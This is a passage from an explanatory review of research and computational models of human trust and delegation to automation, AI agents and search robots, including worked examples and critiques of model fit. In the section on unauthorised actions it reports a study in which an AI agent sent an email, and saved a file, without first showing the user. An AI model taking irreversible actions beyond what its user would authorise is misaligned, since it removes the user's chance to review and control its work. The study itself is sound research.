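One designer had the lowest trust score in the study but still delegated the programming, saying, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." A threshold on trust alone cannot explain this choice, but a rule that compares trust in the AI with self-confidence can, because the designer was even less confident about programming by hand. The study had 20 participants and tested many correlations, so its numerical results are best read as hypotheses, as Ma and colleagues say.

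### Actions that people had not authorised

Operators may be happy to delegate most of a task but not its last step. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students used it for five tasks and rated each on scales from 1 to 5:

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
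|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check files before submitting an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students objected. The task had called for sending an email, and one student admitted telling the agent to send it but had still expected to review it first. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", which is regret that an agent went beyond what its user would have authorised, even when it did the work well. The reaction was milder in the schedule task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them.

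Students rarely wanted the agent to ask before checking an assignment, even though Pochampally and colleagues considered this the most serious task, so high stakes alone do not explain the reaction to the email. Students could look at the agent's answer before submitting anything, but they could not take back a sent email. The researchers suggest that students reacted differently because the email was both irreversible and visible to others. The two tasks also differed in other ways, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause.

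The drop in trust is harder to interpret than the demand for approval. Students rated the email as the least successful task, so they may have trusted the agent less partly because it wrote a weaker email. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, which may have affected their trust. And if the trust ratings already reflect how embarrassing a mistake would have been, as they may, a modeller should not also raise θ for emails.

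The researchers told these students to use the agent, so none of them chose whether to use it. The study shows where they wanted control, but not what they would give up to keep it. An agent that asks permission before every message takes up the user's time, and some users who want to be asked for confirmation may later approve everything without reading it.

A model of delegation may need more than one trust threshold for a single task. An operator could let the agent write an email at a trust of 0.5 but require 0.95 before the agent sends it. A model with one yes-or-no choice for the whole email would wrongly treat this operator as either delegating all of it or refusing.

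### Reasons to keep a task despite trust

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 adults in the United States who had used AI before. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, from travel and personal finance to mental health. Each person considered one randomly chosen task from each area and said how much of it they would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole task, giving 2,601 answers in total.

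People wanted to delegate more in communication and travel, and less in mental health, physical health and professional work. They also wanted to delegate more when they trusted the agent, expected to save money or had already used AI for that task, and less when they worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling. Concern about privacy varied greatly between areas but had no independent association with how much people wanted to delegate.

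Fulfilment is a reason to keep a task, independent of the assistant's competence. The expected-value calculation can include it as a negative cost of manual work. In the floor-search example, driving cost the operator 1 point and the threshold was 0.75. If the operator instead enjoyed driving and valued that enjoyment at 3 points, the threshold would rise to 0.95. If the enjoyment was worth more than 4 points, the operator would keep the task even if the robot never failed, so raising their trust in it would not change the decision.

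Some professionals in Ma and colleagues' study gave other reasons for staying involved. They wanted to be able to defend their work to managers, to find mistakes later, and to have ideas that they would miss if they began with the agent's version. Doing the work would have these benefits even if the agent's output were correct.

Communication was among the areas people in the survey were most willing to delegate, while the email was the task over which students in the OpenClaw experiment most wanted control. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Wheeler and colleagues asked how much of the task the AI should do, and someone can want it to write the whole message and still want to approve it.

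People who wanted at least some AI involvement also described in their own words how the AI should help, and each answer could fit several categories. About 66 per cent asked for help or collaboration and 48 per cent wanted the AI to carry out the task itself, but only 8.8 per cent explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override. Wheeler and colleagues interpret the answers as a preference for limited autonomy. So few people mentioned having the final word that it is hard to say how many feel strongly about it. Perhaps many take it for granted until an agent acts without asking, as the students' agent did.

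### How much does trust explain?

With trust or belief on a scale from 0 to 1, the coefficient is about 10.8 for the Milan students and 1.9 for Biswas and colleagues' participants. Some of this gap is statistical, because the first figure describes how one student's choices change with their own trust, while the second describes an average over a whole sample. Averaging over people with different thresholds flattens the curve. Adjusting for this with a standard approximation reduces the students' figure to about 3.9, which is still about twice the figure for Biswas and colleagues' participants.

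Differences in how the studies measured trust and delegation probably explain much of the rest. The Milan students rated their trust immediately before saying what they would do, and may have wanted the two answers to agree, which carried no penalty. Biswas and colleagues asked for a probability that the AI was right, which leaves out other parts of trust, and their participants could lose money by choosing badly. Wheeler and colleagues also found that trust predicted how much people wanted to delegate, but both answers came from the same questionnaire. Ma and colleagues measured delegation from recordings and found that people's stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to what they did.

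Findings disagree more sharply on how closely delegation follows a person's trust. Among the Milan students, those with higher usual trust were much more willing to delegate (odds ratio about 80 per trust point, confidence interval 28 to 231). Patton and Wickens had found only a low average correlation between people's trust and their use of automation. The results may differ because stated intentions follow trust more closely than use does. Researchers could test this by asking people about their trust and their intention to delegate a task, then giving them that task with a deadline, making checking take real time or effort, and recording what they hand over.

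## Simulating one operator who switches between manual and automatic control

The plant experiments measured how faults change operators' trust, and how their use of automatic control varies with trust and self-confidence. Gao and Lee's 2006 model, extended decision field theory, combines these findings in a simulated operator that forms beliefs about automatic and manual control, chooses one, sees the result and chooses again.

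The original decision field theory, which the psychologists Busemeyer and Townsend published in 1993, describes how a person makes a single choice. Preference builds up as the person's attention moves between possible outcomes, and they choose an option when their preference for it reaches a threshold. In one of Gao and Lee's illustrations, automatic control is worth −500 if the automation has a fault and 500 if the fault affects manual control. Manual control is worth 200 and −200 in the same two cases. Each time the operator thinks about the automation failing, their preference moves 700 points towards manual control, and thinking about a fault in manual control moves it back by the same amount.

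An operator running a plant chooses between manual and automatic control many times, and each choice affects what they see before the next one. The extension links these choices through the operator's beliefs.

### The equations

At any moment, each mode of control has a capability, which is a number for how well it is working. The operator does not know this number but has a belief about it. When the operator can see how a mode is performing, the belief moves towards the truth:

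belief now = last belief + (capability − last belief) ÷ b₁

The value of b₁ depends on the display. With a perfectly clear display, b₁ is 1 and the belief is correct after one step. When b₁ is 10, each step corrects only a tenth of the belief's remaining error.

When the operator cannot see how the mode is performing, the belief drifts back to where it began:

belief now = last belief + (initial belief − last belief) ÷ b₀

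If b₀ is 1, the operator immediately returns to their first impression, but if it is very large, they keep relying on what they last saw.

Trust and self-confidence follow these beliefs with a delay:

T now = (1 − s) × last T + s × belief about automatic control + noise

S now = (1 − s) × last S + s × belief about manual control + noise

The inertia parameter s (distinct from self-confidence, S) sets the length of the delay. Trust matches the belief immediately if s is 1 and does not respond to it if s is 0. The noise is a random amount, different at each step, that represents everything else that affects trust and self-confidence, such as wandering attention.

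The operator's preference for automatic control is the difference between the two:

P = T − S

The operator switches from automatic to manual control when P falls below −θ, and back to automatic when P rises above θ. Between these thresholds, the operator stays in the current mode, so the model has hysteresis.

### A fault and a repair

An invented example without noise shows how the equations work together. Suppose automatic control has a capability of 0.9 and manual control 0.6, and the operator can see both clearly (b₁ = 1). Trust starts at 0.9 and self-confidence at 0.6, so P starts at 0.3. The inertia parameter is 0.5 and θ is 0.27. A fault reduces the automation's capability to 0.2, which is 0.4 worse than manual control. A repair three steps later restores it to 0.9, again 0.3 better than manual control.

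| Step | Automation's capability | Trust | P | Mode after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.300 | Automatic |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.550 | −0.050 | Automatic |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.375 | −0.225 | Automatic |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.288 | −0.3125 | Manual |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.594 | −0.006 | Manual |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.747 | 0.147 | Manual |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.823 | 0.223 | Manual |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.862 | 0.262 | Manual |
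| 8 | 0.9 | 0.881 | 0.281 | Automatic |

The operator takes over at the third step of the fault but does not return to the automation until the fifth step after the repair. They still use the automation at step 2, even though they prefer manual control by 0.225, and still work by hand at step 5, when they prefer the automation by 0.147.

The return takes longer than the takeover because the repaired automation is only 0.3 better than manual control, and P rises slowly toward that value. If the automation were 0.4 better, the operator would return at the third step. If it were only 0.2 better, P would never rise above 0.2 and the operator would stay in manual mode permanently, even though the automation was the better choice. With noise, P would eventually cross the threshold by chance and the operator would return.

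### Automation the operator can see only while using it

The quick return in the example depends on the operator seeing that the automation has been repaired. Gao and Lee point out that operators can see this with some kinds of automation but not others. For example, an air traffic controller can see how well a radar is working even when ignoring its information, but someone who sorts pages by hand cannot see whether a photocopier's automatic sorter has been fixed.

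Suppose the operator in the example can see the automation's performance only in automatic mode. The first three steps are the same, and the operator takes over at step 3 believing that the automation's capability is 0.2. The operator then can't see the effect of the repair. With b₀ at 50, the value Gao and Lee used, the operator's belief moves a fiftieth of the way back to its initial value of 0.9 at each step. It is 0.214 after one step and about 0.33 after ten. P does not rise above 0.27 until the 157th step after the repair, compared with the fifth step when the automation was visible. Noise would usually make the operator return to automatic control sooner, but the delay would still be much longer than when the automation was visible.

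The operator would still return at the 157th step if the fault had not been repaired, because their belief drifts back to their first impression at the same speed either way. Without noise, an operator with a less favourable first impression (an initial belief of 0.8) would never return, because P would settle at 0.2.

The length of the delay therefore depends heavily on b₀. With b₀ = 1, this operator would return at the fifth step. With b₀ at ten billion, the largest value Gao and Lee tried, the operator would effectively never return unless noise pushed P across the threshold. Gao and Lee's plant data could not show which value is realistic. Changing b₀ improved the fit by 5 per cent in one experimental condition and made no difference in the other three.

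Gao and Lee simulated the two kinds of automation in a plant where automatic control was better than manual control except during a fault. The two groups of simulated operators behaved alike until the fault was repaired. Afterwards, those who could always see the automation returned to it more quickly, while many of the others stayed in manual mode.

The researchers suggest that this difference could explain some conflicting results. In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, trust did not recover fully when the pump became reliable again, while other studies found that people went back to repaired automation immediately. The explanation is plausible, but those studies used different tasks, so something else may have caused the disagreement. A better test would give two groups the same plant and faults, but show only one group what the automatic controller would be doing while they worked by hand.

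If the explanation is right, a designer could shorten the delay without improving the automation. For example, while the operator steers a search robot, it could display the route its planner would have chosen, so the operator would notice when the planner had improved.

### The test against plant data

Gao and Lee tested the model on data from an earlier experiment by See. Twenty-four people ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant over three days. Half heard continuous sounds that changed with the state of the plant, and the others heard noise unrelated to it. Each four-minute trial began in automatic mode, and operators could switch modes whenever they liked.

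On the second and third days, operators completed six trials without faults, then ten in which a fault in either automatic or manual control grew larger from trial to trial. Some operators had the automation faults first and others had the manual faults first. Crossing this order with the two kinds of sound gave four conditions of about six people each.

For each of the 28 trials compared, Gao and Lee calculated how the operators were distributed by the share of the trial they spent in automatic control, from none to all of it. They then ran 100 simulated operators through the same faults and compared the two distributions. The model accounted for between 74 and 79 per cent of the variance in the four conditions.

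The simulated operators reproduced the main pattern, in which more people switched to manual control as the automation fault grew. Like real operators, they also usually spent a whole trial in either manual or automatic control.

The model also matched the operators' ratings fairly well. In the condition with informative sound and manual faults first, its average trust correlated at 0.90 with the ratings, and its average self-confidence at 0.86. These results add to the evidence from Gao and Lee's comparison of the model with the behaviour that trust is supposed to explain. The weakest result was a correlation of 0.47 for self-confidence in the condition with unrelated noise and manual faults first. Much of the error came from one participant, whose self-confidence dropped sharply when the faults began. With about six people in a condition, one unusual operator can change the average a good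 deal.

Operators' self-confidence rose most when automation faults led them to use manual control. The model reproduces this rise because, in the model, operators can see how manual control is working only while they use it. These data do not test whether the same is true of automation. Every trial began in automatic mode, so Gao and Lee assumed that operators always had a chance to see how the automation was working.

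### Which parts of the model matter

Gao and Lee also changed one parameter at a time in the condition with informative sound and manual faults first, where the chosen settings explained 79 per cent of the variance:

| Parameter changed | New value | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold θ (chosen: 0.27) | 0 | 6% |
| | 0.7 | 4% |
| Inertia parameter s (chosen: 0.5) | 0 | 38% |
| | 1 | 77% |
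| Display parameter b₁ (chosen: 2) | 1 | 80% |
| | 100 | 35% |
| Initial preference (chosen: 0.3) | −0.8 | 75% |
| | 0 | 77% |
| | 0.8 | 29% |

The threshold θ has the largest effect. With θ at 0, simulated operators change mode whenever noise pushes P across zero, so they switch repeatedly within a trial, which real operators did not do. With θ at 0.7, they rarely leave the mode they started in. In the worked example, an operator with this threshold would never take over from the faulty automation, because P would not fall below −0.4.

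This is good evidence that the model needs a gap between its two thresholds, but weaker evidence that real operators have one. The simulated operators receive new noise at every step, and the gap stops them from reacting to it. A model in which trust varied more smoothly might produce the same all-or-nothing trials with a single threshold. So might one in which operators chose a mode at the start of a trial and reconsidered only if something went wrong. See's data can't be used to test for hysteresis directly, because that requires comparing operators who start in different modes, and every trial began in automatic.

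Removing the delay between belief and trust (s = 1) reduced the fit by only two percentage points. Making beliefs correct after one step (b₁ = 1) improved the fit slightly, although Gao and Lee rejected that value because the plant's display was not perfectly clear. Each change removes one source of delay and leaves the other in place. The records of use therefore suggest that the model needs some delay, but they give little reason to include both kinds. A modeller who needs a simpler simulated operator could probably drop one.

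### How strong is the fit?

Gao and Lee searched for parameter values that fitted the data, then reported how well those values fitted the same data. Some choices had independent support. For instance, they took s from Lee and Moray's earlier work, and the original theory has rules for setting several others. But they chose b₁ partly by how well it fitted the data, using 2 for operators who heard informative sounds and 10 for those who heard unrelated noise, so the model describes the effect of the sounds but did not predict it. A stronger test would have set the parameters using the operators who had automation faults first, then predicted the behaviour of those who had manual faults first.

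Gao and Lee also left much of the operators' experience out of the model's inputs. They assumed that faults alone determined each mode's capability, which they reduced to one number. Every simulated operator in a condition has the same manual capability, although real operators may differ greatly in how well they run the same plant by hand. They acknowledge that a single number may not suit complex systems or situations where something other than faults affects performance.

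They defend the number of parameters in two ways. Each of the six describes a particular mental process, and four come from the original theory. Also, only five are free, because θ is calculated from the amount of noise:

θ = 1.9 × √(2σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in trust and of the noise in self-confidence. This second argument is weak because Gao and Lee chose the multiplier of 1.9 by running simulations, so the formula replaces one adjustable number with another. The sound and noise conditions also have different values of b₁ and σ², which adds two more adjustable numbers. However, Gao and Lee say that a good fit is not sufficient and ask for tests on a greater range of data.

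The paper's noise value also needs checking before anyone rebuilds the model. The paper gives σ² as 0.1 for the operators who heard informative sounds, but its thresholds match a standard deviation of 0.1, or a variance of 0.01. With that variance, the formula gives 0.27, and replacing 1.9 with 5 gives 0.7, as printed. With a variance of 0.1, the results would be 0.85 and 2.24.

Whether 0.1 is the standard deviation of the noise or its variance has a large effect on behaviour. Suppose automatic and manual control are equally good, s is 0.5 and θ is 0.27. With a standard deviation of 0.1, P is above the upper threshold about 5 per cent of the time. With a variance of 0.1, P is above the upper threshold about 30 per cent of the time and below the lower one just as often. An operator with this much noise would keep changing mode, much like the operators with no threshold, who fitted the data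 badly.

### How sharp thresholds produce a smooth curve

Gao and Lee plotted their simulated operators' use of automatic control against T − S and fitted a logit curve to it:

probability of automatic control = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−5.13(T − S + 0.09)))

The decisiveness k is therefore 5.13. When trust equals self-confidence, the curve gives a 61 per cent chance of automatic control, which reflects the simulated operators' initial preference for it.

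The curve fits the model's output very well, with an R² of 0.97, which shows that the simulation produces a smooth S-shaped curve like those earlier researchers had found in real operators. The relevant figures for how much of real operators' behaviour the model explains are the 74 to 79 per cent from the plant, not 97 per cent.

The curve is smooth even though the model has sharp thresholds, because operators with the same T − S can be in different modes. At a difference of 0.1, for example, some are in automatic mode because their preference has fallen from a higher level, and others are still in manual mode because theirs has risen from a lower one. The higher the difference, the more operators have already crossed the upper threshold.

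A researcher who finds such a curve therefore cannot tell whether operators choose partly at random or have two sharp thresholds, unless the records show which mode each operator was using before each choice.

### Operators that perform the task

*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) lists a model by van Maanen and van Dongen as another application of the same preference equation. Other researchers have kept the comparison between trust and self-confidence but changed how the simulated operator learns.

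In *Cognitive Modeling of Automation Adaptation in a Time Critical Task*, Morita, Miwa and colleagues (2020) object that Gao and Lee's simulated operator has no model of the task. It receives the capabilities as inputs and cannot run the plant, so it cannot be used to predict how well a person would perform. Morita and colleagues built their operator in ACT-R, a computer model of human thought that includes realistic times for seeing, deciding and pressing keys.

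The simulated operator keeps a vehicle on a winding line that scrolls down the screen. It can steer with the arrow keys or press the space bar to let an automatic controller steer. In both modes some commands fail, and the experimenters set the success rate of each mode between 30 and 70 per cent. Sixty-three people had done the same task in 25 combinations of these rates, for 40 seconds per combination.

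The simulated operator gives each mode a value and updates it from rewards for following the line:

new value = old value + 0.2 × (reward − old value)

This has the same form as Gao and Lee's belief equation with b₁ set to 5. The value of automatic control serves as trust, and the value of manual control serves as self-confidence. Each value changes only while the operator uses that mode, and the operator can switch only if the other mode's value is at least as high.

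Morita and colleagues compared four versions of the model. The best had an R² of 0.97 for performance and 0.95 for the share of time in automatic control, across the averages for the 25 combinations. A version that lacked both the direct comparison between the two modes and a correction for the slower rewards in manual mode had an R² of only 0.46 for automatic use. Most of the settings were ACT-R's usual ones, so this fit depends less on tuning than the fit to the juice plant does, although the researchers chose the best version using the same data.

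Even the best version changed mode too often, with a typical error of about 6 switches per combination, which is a lot in 40 seconds. Morita and colleagues suggest that adding an emotion such as disappointment might help. Requiring the other mode to be clearly better before the operator switches might also help, though they did not test this. The ACT-R model requires no minimum gap between the modes, which is like setting θ to 0, and Gao and Lee's operators also switched too often at that setting.

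### Reliance without a trust variable

*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) models an operator without representing trust as a separate quantity. The simulated operator, built in ACT-R, stores the information available in each past trial, the choice it made and the outcome. To make a new choice, it combines memories of similar trials, giving more weight to recent and frequent ones.

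In this task, a person searches an aerial image for a target and can ask an automatic assistant or a human commander for a pointer. The assistant's pointer appears at once and is right 70 per cent of the time, while the commander's takes five seconds to appear but is always right. The simulated operator estimates from memory how long the search will take with each helper and chooses the faster one. It then decides separately whether to follow the pointer.

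The model has no trust threshold, but it can still estimate the assistant's reliability. Its average estimates ranged from 0.77 to 0.81 across four displays, compared with ratings of 0.74 to 0.82 from 16 people. The match is close, and all the ACT-R parameters had their default values, but Lebiere and colleagues had developed the model using the same people's data. The result shows that a simulation can produce sensible reliance and plausible reliability ratings without using one to calculate the other. In real people, trust ratings and reliance may likewise be correlated because both draw on the same memories.

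The researchers then used the model to simulate sabotage of the assistant. With the two less informative displays, the simulated operator chose the commander 40 per cent of the time when they spread the extra failures evenly over the session, and 49 per cent when they concentrated about the same number in the first third. But its final estimate of the assistant's reliability was about the same in both cases. If people behave the same way, a trust rating at the end of a session could miss a period when they had largely stopped using the assistant. Lebiere and colleagues present these results as predictions to test in experiments with people.

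### The time a decision takes

Drivers who supervise an automated car may have only seconds to decide whether to take over. *Probabilistic risk uncertainty assessment for driver over-trust and under-trust* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) models this decision with the drift-diffusion model, a close relative of the original decision field theory. Evidence for and against trusting the car accumulates at an average rate v, with random variation, until it reaches either an upper boundary, where the driver relies on the car, or a lower one, where the driver takes over. The model predicts both the choice and how long it takes.

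If the evidence starts halfway between boundaries that are a distance a apart, the formula for the driver's eventual choice simplifies to

probability of relying on the car = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−va))

This is a logit rule in which the distance between the boundaries acts as the decisiveness k. For example, with v at 0.5, moving the boundaries from 2 to 4 units apart raises the probability from 73 to 88 per cent and the average decision time from about 0.9 to 3.0 seconds. A careful driver is more consistent but slower, whereas a simulation that uses only the logit rule can make an operator more decisive without slowing the decisions.

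Ding and colleagues fitted the model to 7,200 observations from a driving simulator, with three levels of reliability and five of task difficulty. Drivers decided faster when the car was more reliable, but their decision times did not consistently rise or fall with difficulty. The fitted model closely reproduced the recorded distributions.

To measure risk, they count an over-trust event whenever a driver relies on the car and it fails. A driver who correctly believes that a car succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and always relies on it, would have such an event in 5 per cent of cases, even though that driver's trust is perfectly calibrated in Lee and See's sense. The measure is therefore better understood as the risk of relying on the car when it fails.

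### Predicting what a driver will do next

In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) fitted a separate threshold model to each of 16 people and tested some of the models on new data. The participants drove a car with self-driving automation through a simulated city with construction zones. They could turn the automation on or off at any time. It never failed, but they did not know this. At some intersections, they rated their trust, mental workload and the risk of an accident.

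In the model, trust changes from one second to the next:

T next = a × T now + b × construction zone + c

The construction-zone term is 1 inside a zone and 0 outside it. Perceived risk and workload have equations of the same form. The driver uses the automation if trust is above one threshold, perceived risk is below another, or workload is above a third. Only one of these conditions has to hold, so a driver with little trust may still use the automation because the road seems safe. The model does not include self-confidence. It also has no hysteresis, because each threshold is the same for turning the automation on and off.

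The fitted thresholds differed in which variables they applied to, as well as in their values. Trust alone accounted for the changes of mode in six drivers' models, and perceived risk alone did in three. Two models combined trust with risk, and one combined trust with workload. In the other four, no threshold was crossed. Simulating drivers who differ only in θ for trust would leave out much of this variety.

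The models predicted the driver's mode correctly more than 80 per cent of the time for 13 of the 16 drivers. High accuracy was easier to reach because many drivers seldom changed mode. For one driver, the model predicted no changes and was still right 90 per cent of the time. Jeevanandam and Jain do not compare their results with a rule that each driver always stays in the same mode.

They then took the seven drivers whose ratings and choices the model had fitted well, estimated the parameters again from the first half of the drive and predicted the second half. Accuracy was above 80 per cent for four drivers, and the model predicted all three takeovers for one of them. Accuracy for the other three drivers was 67, 41 and 36 per cent. For the driver at 41 per cent, it had been 91 per cent when the model was fitted to the whole drive. That driver's workload ratings had not changed in the first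 half, so the model could not be fitted to show how workload would respond to construction zones in the second.

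## Simulating an operator who supervises many robots

A driver uses either manual or automatic control of one car, but an operator with two dozen search robots can steer one and leave the rest to their planner, so the operator delegates more or less by stepping in less or more often. Gao and colleagues simulated this for the rescue mission whose participants complained that robots kept returning to searched rooms. Their system dynamics model tracks average quantities that affect one another through feedback loops and does not simulate individuals.

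### The search-and-rescue experiment

*Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots* (Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli, 2012) fully describes the experiment that produced the data. Forty-eight people worked in pairs, and each pair supervised 24 simulated robots in a search for 34 victims. The robots chose their own routes. The operators watched the camera pictures, marked victims on a map and could drive a robot by hand. Each pair completed three 25-minute trials, with the victims in new places each time. Counting each person's trials separately gives 144.

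Operators spent more time on manual control in later trials than in earlier ones. Gao and colleagues also sorted the trials into low, medium and high groups by how often the operator used manual control, leaving out seven unusual trials. Operators in the low group found the fewest victims. Those in the high group did not find significantly more victims than those in the medium group, but they reported more time pressure.

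Gao and colleagues concluded from these patterns and the interviews that operators had lost trust in the planner and so stepped in more. The complaints had some basis. *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Gao, Cummings and Solovey, 2014) explains that the planner let robots backtrack, though it gave them no credit for visiting a place twice.

But operators may have had other reasons for using manual control. Teams improved with practice, and practice may also have made operators more confident drivers. A rule that compares trust with self-confidence would then predict more manual control in later trials even if trust had not changed. The model has no term for self-confidence.

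Operators also took manual control to mark victims. When they noticed one on a camera, they often had to drive the robot back to bring the victim into view again. Finding victims therefore caused some of the manual control, which may partly explain why the low group both intervened less and marked fewer victims. Across all operators, time spent driving was only weakly correlated with victims marked (0.19).

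In one of each pair's three trials, the system switched operators to another robot after they had spent 35 seconds on one. They drove robots an average of 50 times per trial in this condition, compared with 42 when the system only suggested a switch, and they drove for less time on each occasion. The order of the conditions varied between pairs, so forced switching cannot explain the increase over successive trials. But it could have put some trials in the high group for reasons unrelated to trust, because Gao and colleagues did not separate the conditions when they formed the groups.

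### The trust loop

In the model, the robots find victims at a rate that falls as fewer remain, and the operator's interventions add to that rate. The simulated operator judges the automation by comparing the current rate with an expected one:

perceived capability = current discovery rate ÷ expected discovery rate

Trust then moves towards perceived capability after a delay, an idea that Gao and colleagues adapted from Gao and Lee's model. In its simplest form, this is a first-order lag:

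change in trust per second = (perceived capability − trust) ÷ time constant

A longer time constant makes trust slower to change. When trust falls, the operator intervenes more often, which helps the team find victims faster and raises perceived capability again. This feedback limits the initial loss of trust.

Manual control rises gradually as trust falls in this simulation, with no threshold θ at which the operator stops delegating. A fall in trust from 60 to 59 per cent brings slightly more manual control, as does a fall from 30 to 29. This is a reasonable way to describe someone supervising many robots, but it does not rule out thresholds. An operator who applied a sharp threshold to each robot separately could produce the same smooth rise in total interventions.

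The measure of perceived capability is harder to defend. It counts victims that the operator found by driving robots manually, so the operator's own work raises their trust in the planner. The expected rate also stays the same during the mission, while the actual rate falls as victims run out. Suppose the robots begin at the expected rate and nobody intervenes. Once they have found half the victims, they find new ones half as fast, so perceived capability drops to 50 per cent even though the planner works as well as before. A real operator would probably expect the search to slow down.

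### When more intervention stops helping

A second loop limits how much the operator can add. The model converts the number of interventions into a workload between 0 and 100 per cent. Workload makes little difference up to about 70 per cent, but above that level it makes interventions less effective:

operator's contribution = (interventions ÷ base number) × overload effect

An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose workload is simply 100 per cent minus trust, and the overload effect stays at 1 up to a workload of 70 per cent, then falls steadily to 0.5 at 100 per cent. If the base number is the number of interventions that produces full workload, the contributions are:

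| Trust | Workload | Overload effect | Operator's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 60% | 40% | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 30% | 70% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 15% | 85% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An operator with no trust in the planner works hardest but contributes less than one whose trust is 30 per cent. This is how the model can produce similar results for the medium and high groups even though they intervene at different rates.

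The 70 per cent figure comes from earlier research on utilisation, the share of time an operator is busy. By that measure, overload should have been common in the rescue experiment. Operators who shared all 24 robots with their partner spent an average of 1,055 of the 1,500 seconds driving (70 per cent), and those who each had 12 robots of their own spent 1,167 seconds (78 per cent). The model calculates workload from the number of interventions instead of the time they take, so the point at which overload begins depends on how many interventions the modeller treats as full workload.

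Gao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which frequent intervention made performance worse, including Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*. Their own data provide weaker evidence of overload. The high group felt more time pressure, but its overall workload ratings were not significantly different. Its operators may also have gained little from extra driving because the easy victims were already on the map. Overload and a shortage of easy victims both predict diminishing returns. An experiment could separate the two explanations by adding new victims during the mission so that the supply never ran low.

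### How much depends on the starting trust

After fitting the model to the average operator, Gao and colleagues changed only two settings to reproduce the three groups. They assumed that operators who rarely intervened began with high trust and changed it slowly, while those who often intervened began with low trust and changed it quickly. They then chose the values that fitted each group best.

With a first-order lag, the share of the gap between trust and a constant perceived capability that closes in t seconds is

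1 − e^(−t ÷ time constant)

A mission lasts 1,500 seconds, which is shorter than any of the three time constants. The last column gives an invented case in which perceived capability stays at 40 per cent:

| Group | Starting trust | Time constant | Gap closed by the end | Final trust in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low intervention | 95% | 5,400 s | 24% | 82% |
| Medium intervention | 60% | 3,600 s | 34% | 53% |
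| High intervention | 15% | 1,800 s | 57% | 29% |

All three groups see the same planner for 25 minutes, but their trust levels are still far apart at the end of the mission and in the same order as at the start. Most of that spread comes from the starting values. If every group started at 60 per cent but kept its own time constant, final trust would range only from 49 to 55 per cent. If the groups kept their starting values but shared a time constant of 3,600 seconds, it would range from 24 to 76 per cent, as wide as the range in the table.

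So the model reproduces the differences between groups largely because the modellers put them in at the start. It does not explain why one operator would begin at 15 per cent and another at 95. The groups consist of trials rather than people, so the same person could be in the low group in the first trial and the high group in the third. That person's trust might well have fallen between those trials, but it is less clear why their trust inertia should have changed too.

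### What the close fit shows

The simulated number of victims found by the end was within 2.3 per cent of the real average for every group. The fit over the whole mission looks even better:

| Group | Error in final victims | R² for victims found | R² for interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low intervention | 0.4% | 0.985 | 0.20 |
| Medium intervention | 1.7% | 0.996 | 0.81 |
| High intervention | 2.3% | 0.998 | 0.41 |

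The R² values for victims found are weak evidence because the cumulative count can only go up, and almost any two rising curves will match closely. Suppose a team searches for 34 victims, finds them at a rate proportional to the number left, and has found about 21 after 25 minutes. A straight line matches that curve with an R² of 0.98, even though it doesn't account for trust, workload or the falling number of victims left. The final totals are a little more informative, but Gao and colleagues chose the settings while looking at the same data.

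Gao, Cummings and Solovey (2014) showed that a different kind of model, based on queues, can also match the number of victims found. It treats sightings of victims as customers waiting in a queue and operators as the people who serve them. The model includes the times between sightings, the time operators take to deal with them, error correction and communication between partners, but no term for trust. Across 1,000 simulated trials per condition, the numbers of victims found did not differ significantly from those of the real teams. The model was not meant to explain why operators lose patience with a planner, but its results show that matching the number of victims found is weak evidence for a model's account of trust.

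Interventions are a better test because trust is supposed to control them, and the results there are mixed. The model reproduced the steady rise in the medium group. It did not reproduce the first few minutes in the high group, when operators intervened less than they did soon afterward. Gao and colleagues argue that the R² of 0.20 for the low group is not a failure, because that group's intervention rate hardly changed and left little variation to explain. That is fair, but a flat line would then fit about as well, so the low group's results are not evidence for the trust loop either.

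Even the R² of 0.81 needs some caution. The reported p-values are consistent with R² being the squared correlation across 21 points, which shows whether two curves rise and fall together but not whether they are at the same height. Each point is also a five-minute average that overlaps heavily with the next, so a 25-minute mission has only five non-overlapping averages to compare. The operators never rated their trust, so the simulated trust curve can't be checked against a measured one.

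Gao and colleagues do not claim that starting trust and inertia are the only or best way to represent the differences between groups, and they say that fitting one data set is not enough to validate a model. They had not tested how sensitive the results are to the settings. They also list assumptions that need more work, such as that operators can see from a screen how capable the automation is, notice changes at once and never change their expectations. The model leaves out which robot an operator chooses to drive, and it has a single operator although the data came from pairs.

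### Changing trust before the mission

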